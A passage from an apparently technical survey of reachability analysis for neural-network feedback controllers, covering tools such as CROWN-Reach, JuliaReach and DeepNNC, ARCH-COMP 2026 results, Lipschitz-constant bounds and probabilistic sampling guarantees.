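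A plant that moves continuously needs a different tool. CROWN-Reach, one of the four entrants in the 2026 competition, uses CROWN for the network and Taylor models for the plant. Sasaki and colleagues say it combines the two symbolically but give no details, and a paper on the algorithm is still in preparation. The small loop illustrates the principle. Let x = s. The linear bounds amount to u = −s + e, where e is an unknown error of at most 0.5. Because the plant's state is also written in terms of s, the terms partly cancel, and the next state is 0.5s + 0.5e.

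POLAR represents the network's computation with polynomials in every layer. Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, describe it as mixing Taylor models with Bernstein polynomials, depending on whether the activation function is differentiable. Bernstein polynomials are built from the function's values at evenly spaced points, so they also work for ReLU, which has a kink. After the last layer, the action is a polynomial in the symbols that describe the state, plus an error band, and POLAR can substitute it into the plant model. This preserves the link between state and action, but the band can still grow quickly, as it did in the test by Tian and colleagues.

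Goubault and Putot's own tool, RINO, uses zonotopes for both network and plant, so it doesn't have to convert the symbols between two representations. It requires smooth activation functions. On their benchmarks it was at least ten times as fast as Verisig 2.0, at generally similar precision. RINO also computes inner approximations, which are ranges of values the system can certainly reach, and these limit how loose the outer ranges can be. In a five-second cruise-control run, the outer range for the rear car's position was 159.88 to 161.02 metres and the inner range was 160.03 to 160.87. The true range must lie between the two, so the over-approximation adds at most 0.3 metres to its width. For some other variables the inner range was empty, so this check wasn't possible.

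JuliaReach, the tool of Schilling and colleagues, preserves less than these. It describes the state by a Taylor model and the network's output by a zonotope. Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope keeps the linear terms and replaces the nonlinear terms with their range, so 0.6s² becomes 0.3 ± 0.3. JuliaReach uses the converted state only as input to the network and keeps the original Taylor model, which preserves the links between state variables such as position and speed. But the action enters the new model with its own symbols, so the model doesn't record how the action depends on the state that produced it.

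On the small loop, the zonotope for u spans [−1.5, 1.5], and with fresh symbols the next set would be [−1.75, 1.75], wider than the one from plain intervals. JuliaReach makes up for this lost precision by splitting the starting set. In the 2026 competition it used 240 boxes for one task and 21 for the unicycle. The advantage of the approach is that either half of the program can be replaced without changing the other. It has also worked well in practice. In 2021 JuliaReach was the first tool to analyse every problem in that year's competition. It needed 93 seconds for the unicycle, while Sherlock took 526 and NNV, a star-set tool that loses more of these links, ran out of memory.

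### When one polynomial has to cover a wide set

A Taylor polynomial approximates a function closely near one point, but reachability analysis needs a close approximation across a whole interval. Xie and Alanwar proved that the approximation can fail badly for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid is smooth on the real line, but its denominator is zero at the imaginary numbers ±πi, and a Taylor series around 0 cannot converge farther out than the nearest such point, even along the real line. Once a neuron's input ranges more than π to either side of 0, raising the polynomial's degree eventually makes the bound worse.

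Chebyshev polynomials avoid the problem because the tool fits them to the function's values at points spread over the whole interval. On [−4, 4], the largest error of the degree-4 Taylor polynomial is 0.82, compared with 0.031 for Chebyshev. At degree 32, the Taylor error is about 700 and the Chebyshev error is below 10⁻¹⁰.

Their theorem makes this general. Let d be the distance from the centre of the interval to the nearest point in the complex plane where the function blows up. As the degree N grows, the largest half-width on which a Taylor polynomial can meet an error tolerance tol behaves like

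d · tol^(1/N),

which never gets past d. Chebyshev polynomials have no such cap, and the degree they need grows roughly in proportion to the width. For a sigmoid squeezed horizontally by a factor 1/τ, an interval centred at m has d = √(m² + π²τ²). The cap is therefore tightest at m = 0, where the sigmoid is halfway between its two levels, and it shrinks as the sigmoid gets steeper. A controller that blends two modes with a steep sigmoid is hardest for Taylor methods exactly where it switches.

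Xie and Alanwar replaced Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials in polynomial zonotopes and changed nothing else, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of polynomial. On one system with a fraction in its equations, the Taylor version lost its guarantee at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version completed all 100 steps and proved the specification. On the published neural-network benchmarks they tried, the two versions gave results that agreed to eight significant digits.

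The Taylor and Chebyshev versions differed only when the starting sets were enlarged. On TORA, a cart on a spring steadied by a rotating weight, the Taylor version with a sigmoid network handled starting sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a tanh network, the figures were 108 and 181. The gain did not help with the published safety limits, because the cart's real motion reached those limits first.

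ReLU networks gain nothing, since ReLU is not smooth. In the paper's tests, an ordinary Taylor tool often caught up by splitting the starting set into two or three pieces. The paper acknowledges that part of the early advantage came from a weak baseline. Tightening the error bounds of the paper's own Taylor baseline reduced the lead on the closed loops from 33–38% to 9–22%.

### Working backwards from the goal

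All the methods so far follow the system forward from its starting states. Backward analysis works from the obstacle to find which states lead into it, so it can identify the dangerous starting states rather than only show that some exist. In the small loop, for example, x might be required to stay at or below 0.6 after one step. Without the bump, the next state is 0.5x, so only states above 1.2 break the rule, and no starting state is that large. With the bump, solving 10.5x − 7 > 0.6 and its counterpart on the other side of the peak shows that starting states between about 0.724 and 0.779 break the rule.

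Backward analysis is harder than forward analysis because a network assigns one action to each state, but many states can lead to the same place. A tool therefore has to search the whole region in which the system might operate. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, shrink this region repeatedly. They encode a ReLU network and a straight-edged enclosure of the plant as a mixed-integer program, and solve for the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that might lead into the target. These values define a box that replaces the original search region. The enclosures are tighter inside this box, so solving again can shrink it further. On a six-variable model of a turning aircraft, this gave a box about 3,000 times smaller by volume than the one from the previous best tool.

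Disturbances make two kinds of backward set necessary. For an obstacle, the analyst needs every state from which some disturbance could cause a collision, so the computed set may include extra states but must not omit any. For a goal, the analyst needs states from which the system arrives whatever the disturbance, so the computed set must not include any state that could miss the goal. To find goal sets, Akinwande and colleagues sample states, keep those that a forward calculation shows are certain to reach the goal, and fit a large box among them. Because the states between the samples are untested, they then use another forward calculation to prove that every state in the box reaches the goal.

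FABRIC runs forward for most of the steps and backward for the last few, then compares the sets where they meet. The system reaches its goal if the last forward set lies inside the backward goal set. The system avoids the obstacle if no forward set overlaps the obstacle and the last forward set doesn't overlap any of the whole backward obstacle set.

How much time this saves depends heavily on the problem. For the largest unicycle network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the system reached its goal and 409 to prove avoidance, about 793 in total, although only three of the 50 steps ran backward. On TORA, the backward steps only increased the time, from three seconds to about 26. On the largest aircraft network, FABRIC was faster than forward analysis at proving avoidance but slower at proving that the system reached its goal, and the two proofs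 together took about twice as long. FABRIC handles only ReLU networks and discrete-time plants.

### The 2026 competition

Four tools, all white-box, entered the neural-network category of ARCH-COMP 2026, the yearly competition that supplies several of the benchmarks above. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax combines CROWN with boxes or flat-sided sets that it moves continuously through time. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach work as described earlier. All four ran on the same hardware, and the category had 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. The organisers do not rank the entrants. No network had more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

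The table gives each outcome and the time in seconds. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU network | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 65.6 |
| TORA, tanh network | proved, 2.4 | proved, 5.9 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
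| TORA, sigmoid network | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.1 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | violated, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67.3 | – | proved, 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
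| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 proved, 5 violated | 3 proved, 5 violated | – | 2 proved, 2 violated |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | unclear, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33.4 | proved, 3,465.8 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard network | proved, 411.6 | proved, 134.9 | – | not proved |
| Navigation, robust network | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22.5 | proved, 32.6 | proved, 7.6 |
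| Cart and pole | proved from a smaller start, 227.2 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

The tools differ most sharply on the quadrotor. Its state has 12 variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and its altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach's sets were too loose to decide the question, and it succeeded only when the starting range of each of the six variables was a hundred times narrower. On the "less robust" double pendulum, CORA could not decide the question, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded after splitting the starting set into 225 and 72 pieces, respectively.

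Some entries are for a slightly different problem from the benchmark. immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action until the next reading. This difference alone changes the result on the single pendulum, where a network that is safe when each action is held for 0.05 seconds misses its target under continuous control. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's attitude-control result as a violation in their table but as a proof in their text.

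In the collision-avoidance task, the pilot may respond to advice with any of several accelerations. The tools' proofs cover only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

Nobody solved the docking task. A spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres from its target along each of two axes, with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second along each, and for 40 seconds must stay below

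0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

metres per second. Sasaki and colleagues blame this curved speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the set. The starting states themselves leave very little room, however. At the nearest corner the limit is about 0.403 and the fastest start is already at 0.396, so an over-approximation that adds 2% to the speed there breaks the rule at once. JuliaReach did prove the property after halving the range of starting speeds, which brings the fastest start down to 0.198, below the limit at any distance.

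The cart and pole is difficult for another reason. Its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run requires 500 rounds of approximation.

The violations came from a much simpler technique. CORA and CROWN-Reach both search for failing runs by simulation, which doesn't require the weights. CROWN-Reach refuted the "more robust" double pendulum with a single run from the corner of the starting set where every variable is largest. JuliaReach refuted the airplane with a run from the corresponding corner, which broke the specification within seven control steps, and computed guaranteed bounds on that run. The proofs in the table required white-box analysis, but someone with query access to the controller and the equations of motion could have found most of the failures.

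The set of solved tasks hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The main progress was in speed. A rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model code cut its run time on the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

In the navigation task, a robot must drive around an obstacle and be at its goal after six seconds. Two networks of the same size were trained to do this. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using single states. The other was trained on small sets, each surrounding a state. Each set was carried through the network, and the weights were adjusted using the whole output set.

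Both networks meet the specification, but this is easier to prove for the robust one. CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard network, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. Robust training probably helps because it discourages steep responses, like the bump in the small loop, which magnify every approximation error. This is one pair of networks on one task, but the robust network was easier to verify with all three tools that were run on both, and those tools use quite different sets.

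The bounds can also guide training. CROWN's calculation is differentiable, so one can compute how adjusting any weight slightly would change the final bound. A trainer can therefore push the weights towards a network whose bounds are tight enough for a proof. Li and colleagues use this to train controllers together with the functions that prove them stable, and immrax's developers designed it to serve the same purpose. As with the rounding layer of Tian and colleagues, the owner has to choose this method before or during training.

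## Bounding the reachable set from queries and a Lipschitz constant

An analyst who can't see the weights can still bound the behavior of a network, or of the whole control loop, between queried inputs, given a Lipschitz constant. The algebra takes only a few lines, and most of the difficulty is in finding a constant that is valid but small enough for the bound to be useful.

### From two queries to a bound

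Let f be a function of one variable with Lipschitz constant L, and suppose we have queried it at a and b. At a point x between them, f can have risen by at most L(x − a) since a, and it can fall by at most L(b − x) before b. So

f(x) ≤ f(a) + L(x − a) and f(x) ≤ f(b) + L(b − x).

Adding the two inequalities and halving gives

f(x) ≤ [f(a) + f(b)]/2 + L(b − a)/2.

The right-hand side no longer contains x, so the bound holds on the whole interval. The same argument downwards gives a lower bound with a minus sign before the last term. The two upper lines cross at

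x* = (a + b)/2 + [f(b) − f(a)]/(2L),

which is the only place where f could reach the upper bound, and so the natural place for the next query.

In the small loop, the map from one state to the next is f(x) = 0.5x. Suppose the analyst knows the plant and has a guarantee that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Changing x by one unit then changes x + 0.5u by at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Five evenly spaced queries from −1 to 1 return −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The last interval has the highest upper bound, (0.25 + 0.5)/2 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.75, so by symmetry the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. Nine queries give [−0.625, 0.625], and eleven give [−0.6, 0.6], which proves the specification used earlier.

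Interval analysis gave the same bounds for the same number of pieces, because the constant 1.5 also allows for a network that pushes x outwards as hard as the real one pulls it in. The loop's true constant is 0.5, and with that value two queries at the ends give the exact answer. For a larger constant L, proving [−0.6, 0.6] takes 10(L − 0.5) equal intervals, so each unit added to L requires ten more queries.

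Even spacing wastes queries. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, a classical method for finding a function's minimum or maximum, instead always queries x* in the interval whose bound is most extreme. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) shows that it spends few queries in regions far from the optimum. The analysis also covers function values with errors of up to α, which require widening the bound by α. This case matters for reachability because the values usually come from a simulator that rounds.

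### How DeepNNC applies this to a closed loop

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) presents DeepNNC, a tool built on this principle. It queries the closed loop rather than the network. For each query, it simulates the loop from a starting state x₀ up to time t and records one state variable, φ(x₀). The smallest and largest values of φ over the starting set bound that variable at time t. DeepNNC searches the original starting set separately for each t, so it never computes one reachable set from another and avoids the wrapping effect. It does not use the network's weights, and it accepts any mixture of activation functions that have a Lipschitz constant.

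Zhang and colleagues first prove that φ has a Lipschitz constant at all. Let L_x and L_u limit how fast the plant's rate of change responds to the state and to the action, and let L_n be the network's constant. Take two runs that start at x₀ and y₀. During one control step each action stays fixed, and the two actions differ by at most L_n|x₀ − y₀|. Splitting the difference between the two rates of change into a part due to the actions and a part due to the states gives, at time s into the step,

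gap(s) ≤ (1 + L_u L_n s)|x₀ − y₀| + L_x ∫₀ˢ gap(τ) dτ.

Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about quantities that grow in proportion to their own size, turns this into

gap(s) ≤ (1 + L_u L_n s) e^(L_x s) |x₀ − y₀|.

Each step starts with the gap left by the previous one, so the factors multiply, and their product is finite after any finite number of steps.

It can also be very large. If all three constants are 1 and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, each step contributes a factor of about 1.22, and 50 steps give about 17,000. The small loop's factor of 1.5 per step grows to 58 after ten steps, while the true constant at that point is about 0.001. Using 58 as the constant, an analyst would need 98 evenly spaced queries to show that the state stays within ±0.6 at step ten, although it is within 0.001 of zero. DeepNNC uses the theorem only to show that a constant exists, and gets the value it uses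 in another way.

DeepNNC follows the classical search pattern. To find a minimum, it queries the two ends of the starting range, computes the lower bound between them and splits the interval at the crossing point. It then keeps splitting whichever interval has the lowest bound until the lowest value found and the lowest bound differ by at most a tolerance ε, or until it reaches a set number of iterations. The same search on −φ finds the maximum.

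With several starting variables, DeepNNC nests one search inside another. For two variables it defines

g(x₁) = the minimum of φ(x₁, x₂) over x₂,

and minimises g as a function of one variable. A single query of g is then a complete inner search over x₂. The inner answer is only accurate to some ε₂, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this adds at most ε₂ to the outer error. The number of simulations multiplies with each further variable.

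### Is DeepNNC sound?

The paper states that DeepNNC is "sound anytime", meaning a user can interrupt the search at any iteration and still get a set that contains every reachable state. The proof considers the interval containing the true minimum and shows that the computed bound is below that minimum. This step is valid only if the Lipschitz constant used for the interval is at least as large as the true one. *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions* (2013) states the same condition for this family of searches.

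DeepNNC doesn't have such a constant, so it estimates one. It computes the slope between each pair of neighbouring queries and takes

L = r × (largest sampled slope), with r > 1.

A second version gives each interval its own constant, which is r times the largest of four numbers. Three are the sampled slopes of the interval and its two neighbours. The fourth is the largest slope across all intervals, scaled in proportion to the interval's length, so the constant depends more on global information for long intervals and more on nearby slopes for short ones.

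Both formulas fail on the bump version of the small loop. None of the five queries falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so every sampled slope is 0.5. With r = 1.5, the estimated constant is 0.75 and the upper bound is 0.375 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.5625, but the loop can reach 0.875. If the limit were 0.6, DeepNNC would wrongly pass this loop as safe.

Running the search longer doesn't reveal the bump. The next query falls at 0.917, and the next one in the interval containing the bump falls at 0.847. The output at both points is exactly x/2, so the Lipschitz estimate stays at 0.75, and the upper bound between 0.5 and 0.847 drops to 0.467. Since the output at x = 1 is already 0.5, the search never returns to that interval and settles on a maximum of 0.5, however small the tolerance.

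Zhang and colleagues argue that r > 1 prevents an underestimate, because the largest sampled slope approaches the true one as the number of queries grows. That convergence holds if the queries eventually fill the whole range, but the search is fast because it leaves much of the range unqueried. A result about infinitely many queries also can't justify stopping the search at any time. No fixed r is large enough for every function. In this example r would have to be at least 21, and a narrower bump of the same height would need a larger r.

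A valid constant repairs the proof but loosens the bound. The bump network's steepest slope is 21, so 1 + 0.5 × 21 = 11.5 is valid for the loop. At five queries the upper bound becomes 0.375 + 11.5 × 0.25 = 3.25, which is sound but useless. But the valid constant moves the next query to about 0.761, which lies on the bump. The loop moves from there to 0.772, which disproves the safety claim. This is partly luck, because the bump sits near the middle of its interval, but a search with a valid constant can't discard an interval that might still contain a violation. Proving a safe network safe also takes more queries. With a constant of 11.5, the original loop needs 111 evenly spaced queries instead of 11.

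So DeepNNC's result is best treated as a good estimate of the reachable set. It isn't guaranteed to be sound, and by the impossibility argument, no method with only query access can be. If a user supplied a certified Lipschitz constant, the same search would be sound, apart from errors in the simulator.

More sophisticated sampling has the same limit. In *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) concentrate their samples where steep slopes seem most likely. On small networks, their estimates from 50,000 samples closely tracked the exact constant. But they point out that the largest sampled slope is always a lower bound on the true constant, while a proof requires an upper bound. CLEVER, a well-known method, estimates the constant by fitting an extreme-value distribution to sampled slopes and extrapolating. According to *Principles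 of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), its estimates are often tight but have no formal certificate.

### DeepNNC's experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepNNC on six benchmarks, each with four networks: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and a mix of ReLU and tanh. DeepNNC took 0.42 to 3.69 seconds on each of the 24 networks. ReachNN* took 5 to 13,350 seconds and returned no result on three. Sherlock, which handled only the six ReLU networks, took 3 to 143 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took 7 to 190 seconds on the sigmoid and tanh networks and failed on one.

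The paper reports an average speed-up of 768 times over ReachNN*, 56 over Verisig 2.0 and 37 over Sherlock. One controller, which accounts for about two thirds of ReachNN*'s total time, raises the first figure a lot, but the median speed-up over ReachNN* is still about 120 times.

For six of the controllers, the paper also compares the areas of the computed sets at a chosen time. The last column gives the area spanned by 1,000 simulated runs.

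| Controller | DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN* | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1, sigmoid | 0.45 s, area 7.8 | 47 s, area 21 | 75 s, area 145 | 0.3 |
| Benchmark 2, sigmoid | 0.50 s, area 12 | 7 s, area 52 | 13 s, area 114 | 5.7 |
| Benchmark 5, sigmoid | 0.70 s, area 3.5 | 190 s, area 3.7 | 27 s, area 98 | 1.7 |
| Benchmark 5, tanh | 0.71 s, area 3.4 | 179 s, area 3.8 | no time given, area 78 | 1.3 |
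| Benchmark 6, sigmoid | 3.62 s, area 6.2 | 83 s, area 6.5 | 13,350 s, area 142 | 3.5 |
| Benchmark 6, tanh | 3.65 s, area 6.7 | 70 s, area 7.2 | 2,416 s, area 185 | 3.6 |

DeepNNC's sets are the smallest each time, though on benchmarks 5 and 6 they are only 4% to 10% smaller than Verisig 2.0's. They are about twice as large as the simulated area in most rows and 26 times as large in the first, although the paper calls them slightly larger. Some of that excess is unavoidable, since simulated runs can only underestimate the true set.

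The comparison favors DeepNNC because its rivals compute sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state, which takes more time and makes the sets larger. DeepNNC's sets did contain all the simulated runs, but simulations, like the sampled slopes, can miss the most extreme cases.

The largest test was the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables. Six of them start anywhere between 0 and 1, and for two seconds the sideways position must stay within ±0.5 and three angles within ±1. Zhang and colleagues restricted the six variables to between 0.9 and 1, a millionth of the starting volume. They concluded that the system is unsafe because the computed sets left the permitted region. This conclusion is right, since a system is unsafe if any part of its starting set is, but JuliaReach needed only one run to show this in the 2026 competition. The case doesn't test whether DeepNNC could prove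 anything about a system with six uncertain starting variables.

### Computing a valid constant from the weights

A certified constant normally comes from the weights, so the analysis is no longer purely black-box. The simplest calculation multiplies the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input, and activation functions such as ReLU and tanh never stretch a change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the product as certified and quick to compute but typically loose.

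LipSDP, the standard method for something tighter, compares two runs of the network. Let Δz be the difference between the two inputs to a neuron and Δy the difference between its outputs. Since the activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1, Δy(Δz − Δy) can't be negative. LipSDP looks for a non-negative multiplier λ for each neuron, and for the smallest L, such that

L²|Δx|² − |Δu|² − Σ λᵢ Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0

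for all possible differences. The sum is never negative in a real network, so the inequality implies |Δu| ≤ L|Δx|. Finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers handle but that gets expensive as neurons are added.

For the original small network, both multipliers equal 4 and L = 2. The left-hand side is then

(2Δx + Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + 2(Δy₁ + Δy₂)²,

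which is plainly never negative. The true constant is 1, however. LipSDP lets each neuron have any slope between 0 and 1, so it allows for both being switched on together, which never happens here. Working out all three constants for both networks gives:

| Constant of the network alone | Original | With the bump |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2 | 109.6 |
| LipSDP | 2 | 42 |
| Exact | 1 | 21 |

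One variant of LipSDP, which also links different neurons, can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron, as above, because the linked variant has known counterexamples. In *ExLipBaB*, Splittgerber (2026) reports that the linked variant gave 5,895 on a network trained on bicycle-sharing data, while the exact constant was 10,802. A proof that used the smaller number would rely on an underestimate, as would one that used sampled slopes.

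*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses a Lipschitz constant L from LipSDP in a search much like DeepNNC's. It evaluates the network at the centre of a box of states and subtracts L times half the box's diagonal to get a lower bound. It splits the most promising boxes along their longest side and discards those that can't contain the minimum. A constant valid on a region is also valid on every part of it, so the tool needs the weights only before each search begins, and during the search it only runs the network.

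They also compute the constant for plant and network together, which preserves some of the cancellation between them. In the small loop, the next state changes at the rate 1 − 0.5(α₁ + α₂), where α₁ and α₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. This rate lies between 0 and 1, so LipSDP certifies a constant of 1 for the loop. Adding up the separate constants would give 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Proving [−0.6, 0.6] takes six queries with a constant of 1 and 16 with a constant of 2.

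Their method covers linear plants in discrete time and computes each set from the previous one, so the wrapping effect returns. To limit it, they rotate the boxes to fit simulated runs. They tested the method on a point mass with a position and a speed, controlled by a network with 15 hidden neurons. Computing five steps took 0.99 seconds at a tolerance of 0.1 and 1.52 seconds at 0.001. Two white-box tools took 0.89 and 2.01 seconds, so certified constants needn't make the approach slow on a problem of this size. Using a network trained to have a smaller constant cut the number of boxes at the finest tolerance from 8,800 to 2,900.

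### The best certified constants of 2025 and 2026

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but many controllers are small enough to attempt it. Splittgerber's ExLipBaB splits the input space until the network is linear on each piece, where the constant is the norm of a matrix. It works for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Stopping it early still gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

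On a network with nine inputs and two layers of 16 neurons, finding the Lipschitz constant of 11.21 took 21 seconds, and LipSDP had given 11.22. The bicycle network, with 13 inputs and 44 hidden neurons, took almost 11 hours. For one network trained on wine data, restricting the inputs to a box that let each vary by 0.1 either way reduced the constant from 4.23 to 3.32 and the time to find it from about six minutes to five seconds.

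Deeper networks need an approximation. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, split LipSDP's large problem into one small problem per layer, so computing time grows in proportion to depth. They also bound the inputs each neuron can receive when the network's input stays in the region of interest, and narrow the neuron's range of slopes to match. On the half [0, 1] of the small loop's range, for example, the first neuron is always off and the second always on, so both slopes are known and the constant is exactly 1.

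The gain can be very large. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the region, their certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude and approached that slope. Controllers are much shallower, so the gain for them is smaller.

Another method bounds the network's derivatives directly, the way CROWN bounds its outputs. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes this approach, when combined with branch and bound, as nearly as tight as exact solvers on larger models. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes such bounds for many regions at once on a GPU. This suits a search that repeatedly splits boxes, since each box can have its own certified Lipschitz constant.

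The exact method seems best for a small ReLU controller, and a local bound seems best for larger or smooth ones. But a local constant is valid only while the loop's state stays in the region where the analyst computed it. It therefore suits a step-by-step analysis, which bounds the state at each step, better than it suits DeepNNC, which goes directly from the start to time t.

A long jump needs a Lipschitz constant for the whole loop that doesn't grow with time. The network's constant alone isn't enough to derive one, even when it is exact. The networks u = −x and u = x both have constant 1, but in the small loop the first halves the state at every step and the second increases it by half. The network's constant leaves out how the network and plant interact. For linear plants, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) keep part of this coupling in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural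 Network Feedback Systems*. The size of the problem they solve depends on the plant and the network's last two layers, but not on the network's depth.

They use this to prove that any two runs of the loop converge. The proof supplies a matrix P for which the quantity (x − x′)ᵀP(x − x′) shrinks at every step, where x and x′ are the states of the two runs. When the model has no other uncertain parts, it follows that the distance between the runs never exceeds its starting value times

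√(largest eigenvalue of P / smallest eigenvalue of P).

That number is a valid Lipschitz constant for the closed loop at every future time. A search like DeepNNC's could use it to bound the state at a distant step without the exponential factor in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

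## Random sampling and probabilistic guarantees

If the analyst draws the starting states at random, the runs support the claim that another run, drawn in the same way, will probably stay inside the set estimated from the earlier ones. This is weaker than a proof that the network is safe, which queries alone can't provide, and it gives no assurance about any particular starting state. The runs can be recordings of the real plant, in which case the analyst needs no equations and the claim covers friction, noise and anything else a model might leave out.

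### Two probabilities instead of a proof

Let V be the probability that a new run leaves the estimated set. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare several methods whose guarantees all have the form

P(V > ε) ≤ β.

ε is an upper bound on the probability that a new run leaves the computed set. The sampled runs may be unrepresentative and produce a set for which this bound fails, but the probability of that is at most β, so the confidence is 1 − β. Statisticians call this a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to the confidence.

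Suppose we draw 100 starting states uniformly from [−1, 1], run the small loop for one step from each, and report the range from the lowest next state to the highest. The 100 results cut the probability into 101 pieces, and the range misses the two outermost. The pieces are interchangeable, so the two outermost are as likely to add up to more than ε as the two lowest. The two lowest do so only if at most one result falls in the lowest ε of the probability, and the chance of that is

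(1 − ε)^100 + 100ε(1 − ε)^99.

For ε = 0.05, the failure probability is about 3.7%, so we can be about 96.3% confident that the range contains at least 95% of the probability mass, whatever the network.

If the network's bump is as high as before but only 0.001 wide, a random start lands on it with probability 0.0005, so all 100 samples miss it about 95% of the time (0.9995^100). We would then report a range within ±0.5, although the loop can reach 0.875. The PAC guarantee still holds, because the bump affects only 0.05% of starts and the guarantee allows up to 5% of starts to fall outside the reported range. A range proven for every initial state would have to include 0.875.

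The wider bump from the earlier sections is easier to find because it causes violations of the ±0.6 limit from 2.8% of starting states. With 100 random runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 94%.

The number of runs needed grows slowly as the required confidence rises, but quickly as the failures to be ruled out become rarer. If the analyst fixes a set in advance and N new runs all stay inside it, the guarantee holds when (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. With ε and β both at 5%, this takes 59 runs. Cutting β to one in a billion raises the number to only 405. With β still at 5%, cutting ε to 0.05%, the share of starts on the narrow bump, raises it to about 6,000.

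### Choosing a set from the runs

Usually the analyst doesn't have a set in advance and has to choose one after seeing the runs. Scenario optimisation picks the smallest set of a given shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid, that contains all N runs. The analyst may also discard k runs that stand in the way of a smaller set. If d numbers describe the set and the optimisation problem is convex, which rules out false local optima, the PAC guarantee holds when

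C(k+d−1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to k+d−1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. An interval has two ends, so d = 2, and if no runs are discarded, the formula reduces to the one in the small example. With ε and β both at 5%, an interval needs 93 runs. A box around 12 state variables has d = 24 and needs roughly 650 runs, a much smaller increase than a grid over the 12 dimensions would require.

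PAC learning, the theory that gave the guarantee its name, explains why an analyst who chooses a set after seeing the runs needs more of them. Suppose the analyst lists H candidate sets beforehand and then picks one that contains all N runs. If a candidate is bad, meaning V > ε, it contains all N runs with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The probability that at least one bad candidate does so is at most H(1 − ε)^N. With 1,000 candidates, and with ε and the allowed probability of this failure both set to 5%, the analyst needs 194 runs, compared with 59 for a single set fixed in advance. For infinite families of sets, a measure of the family's complexity replaces H.

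The holdout method avoids this cost by testing the chosen set on M fresh runs. If k of them leave the set, the bound ε is the largest e for which

Σ C(M, j) eʲ(1 − e)^(M−j) ≥ β, summing over j from 0 to k.

Any method can produce the estimated reachable set, including a neural network, and nothing has to be convex. But the guarantee requires test runs that were not used to choose the set, so it no longer holds if an engineer sees a failure, adjusts the set and tests it on the same runs.

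### Conformal prediction and its average

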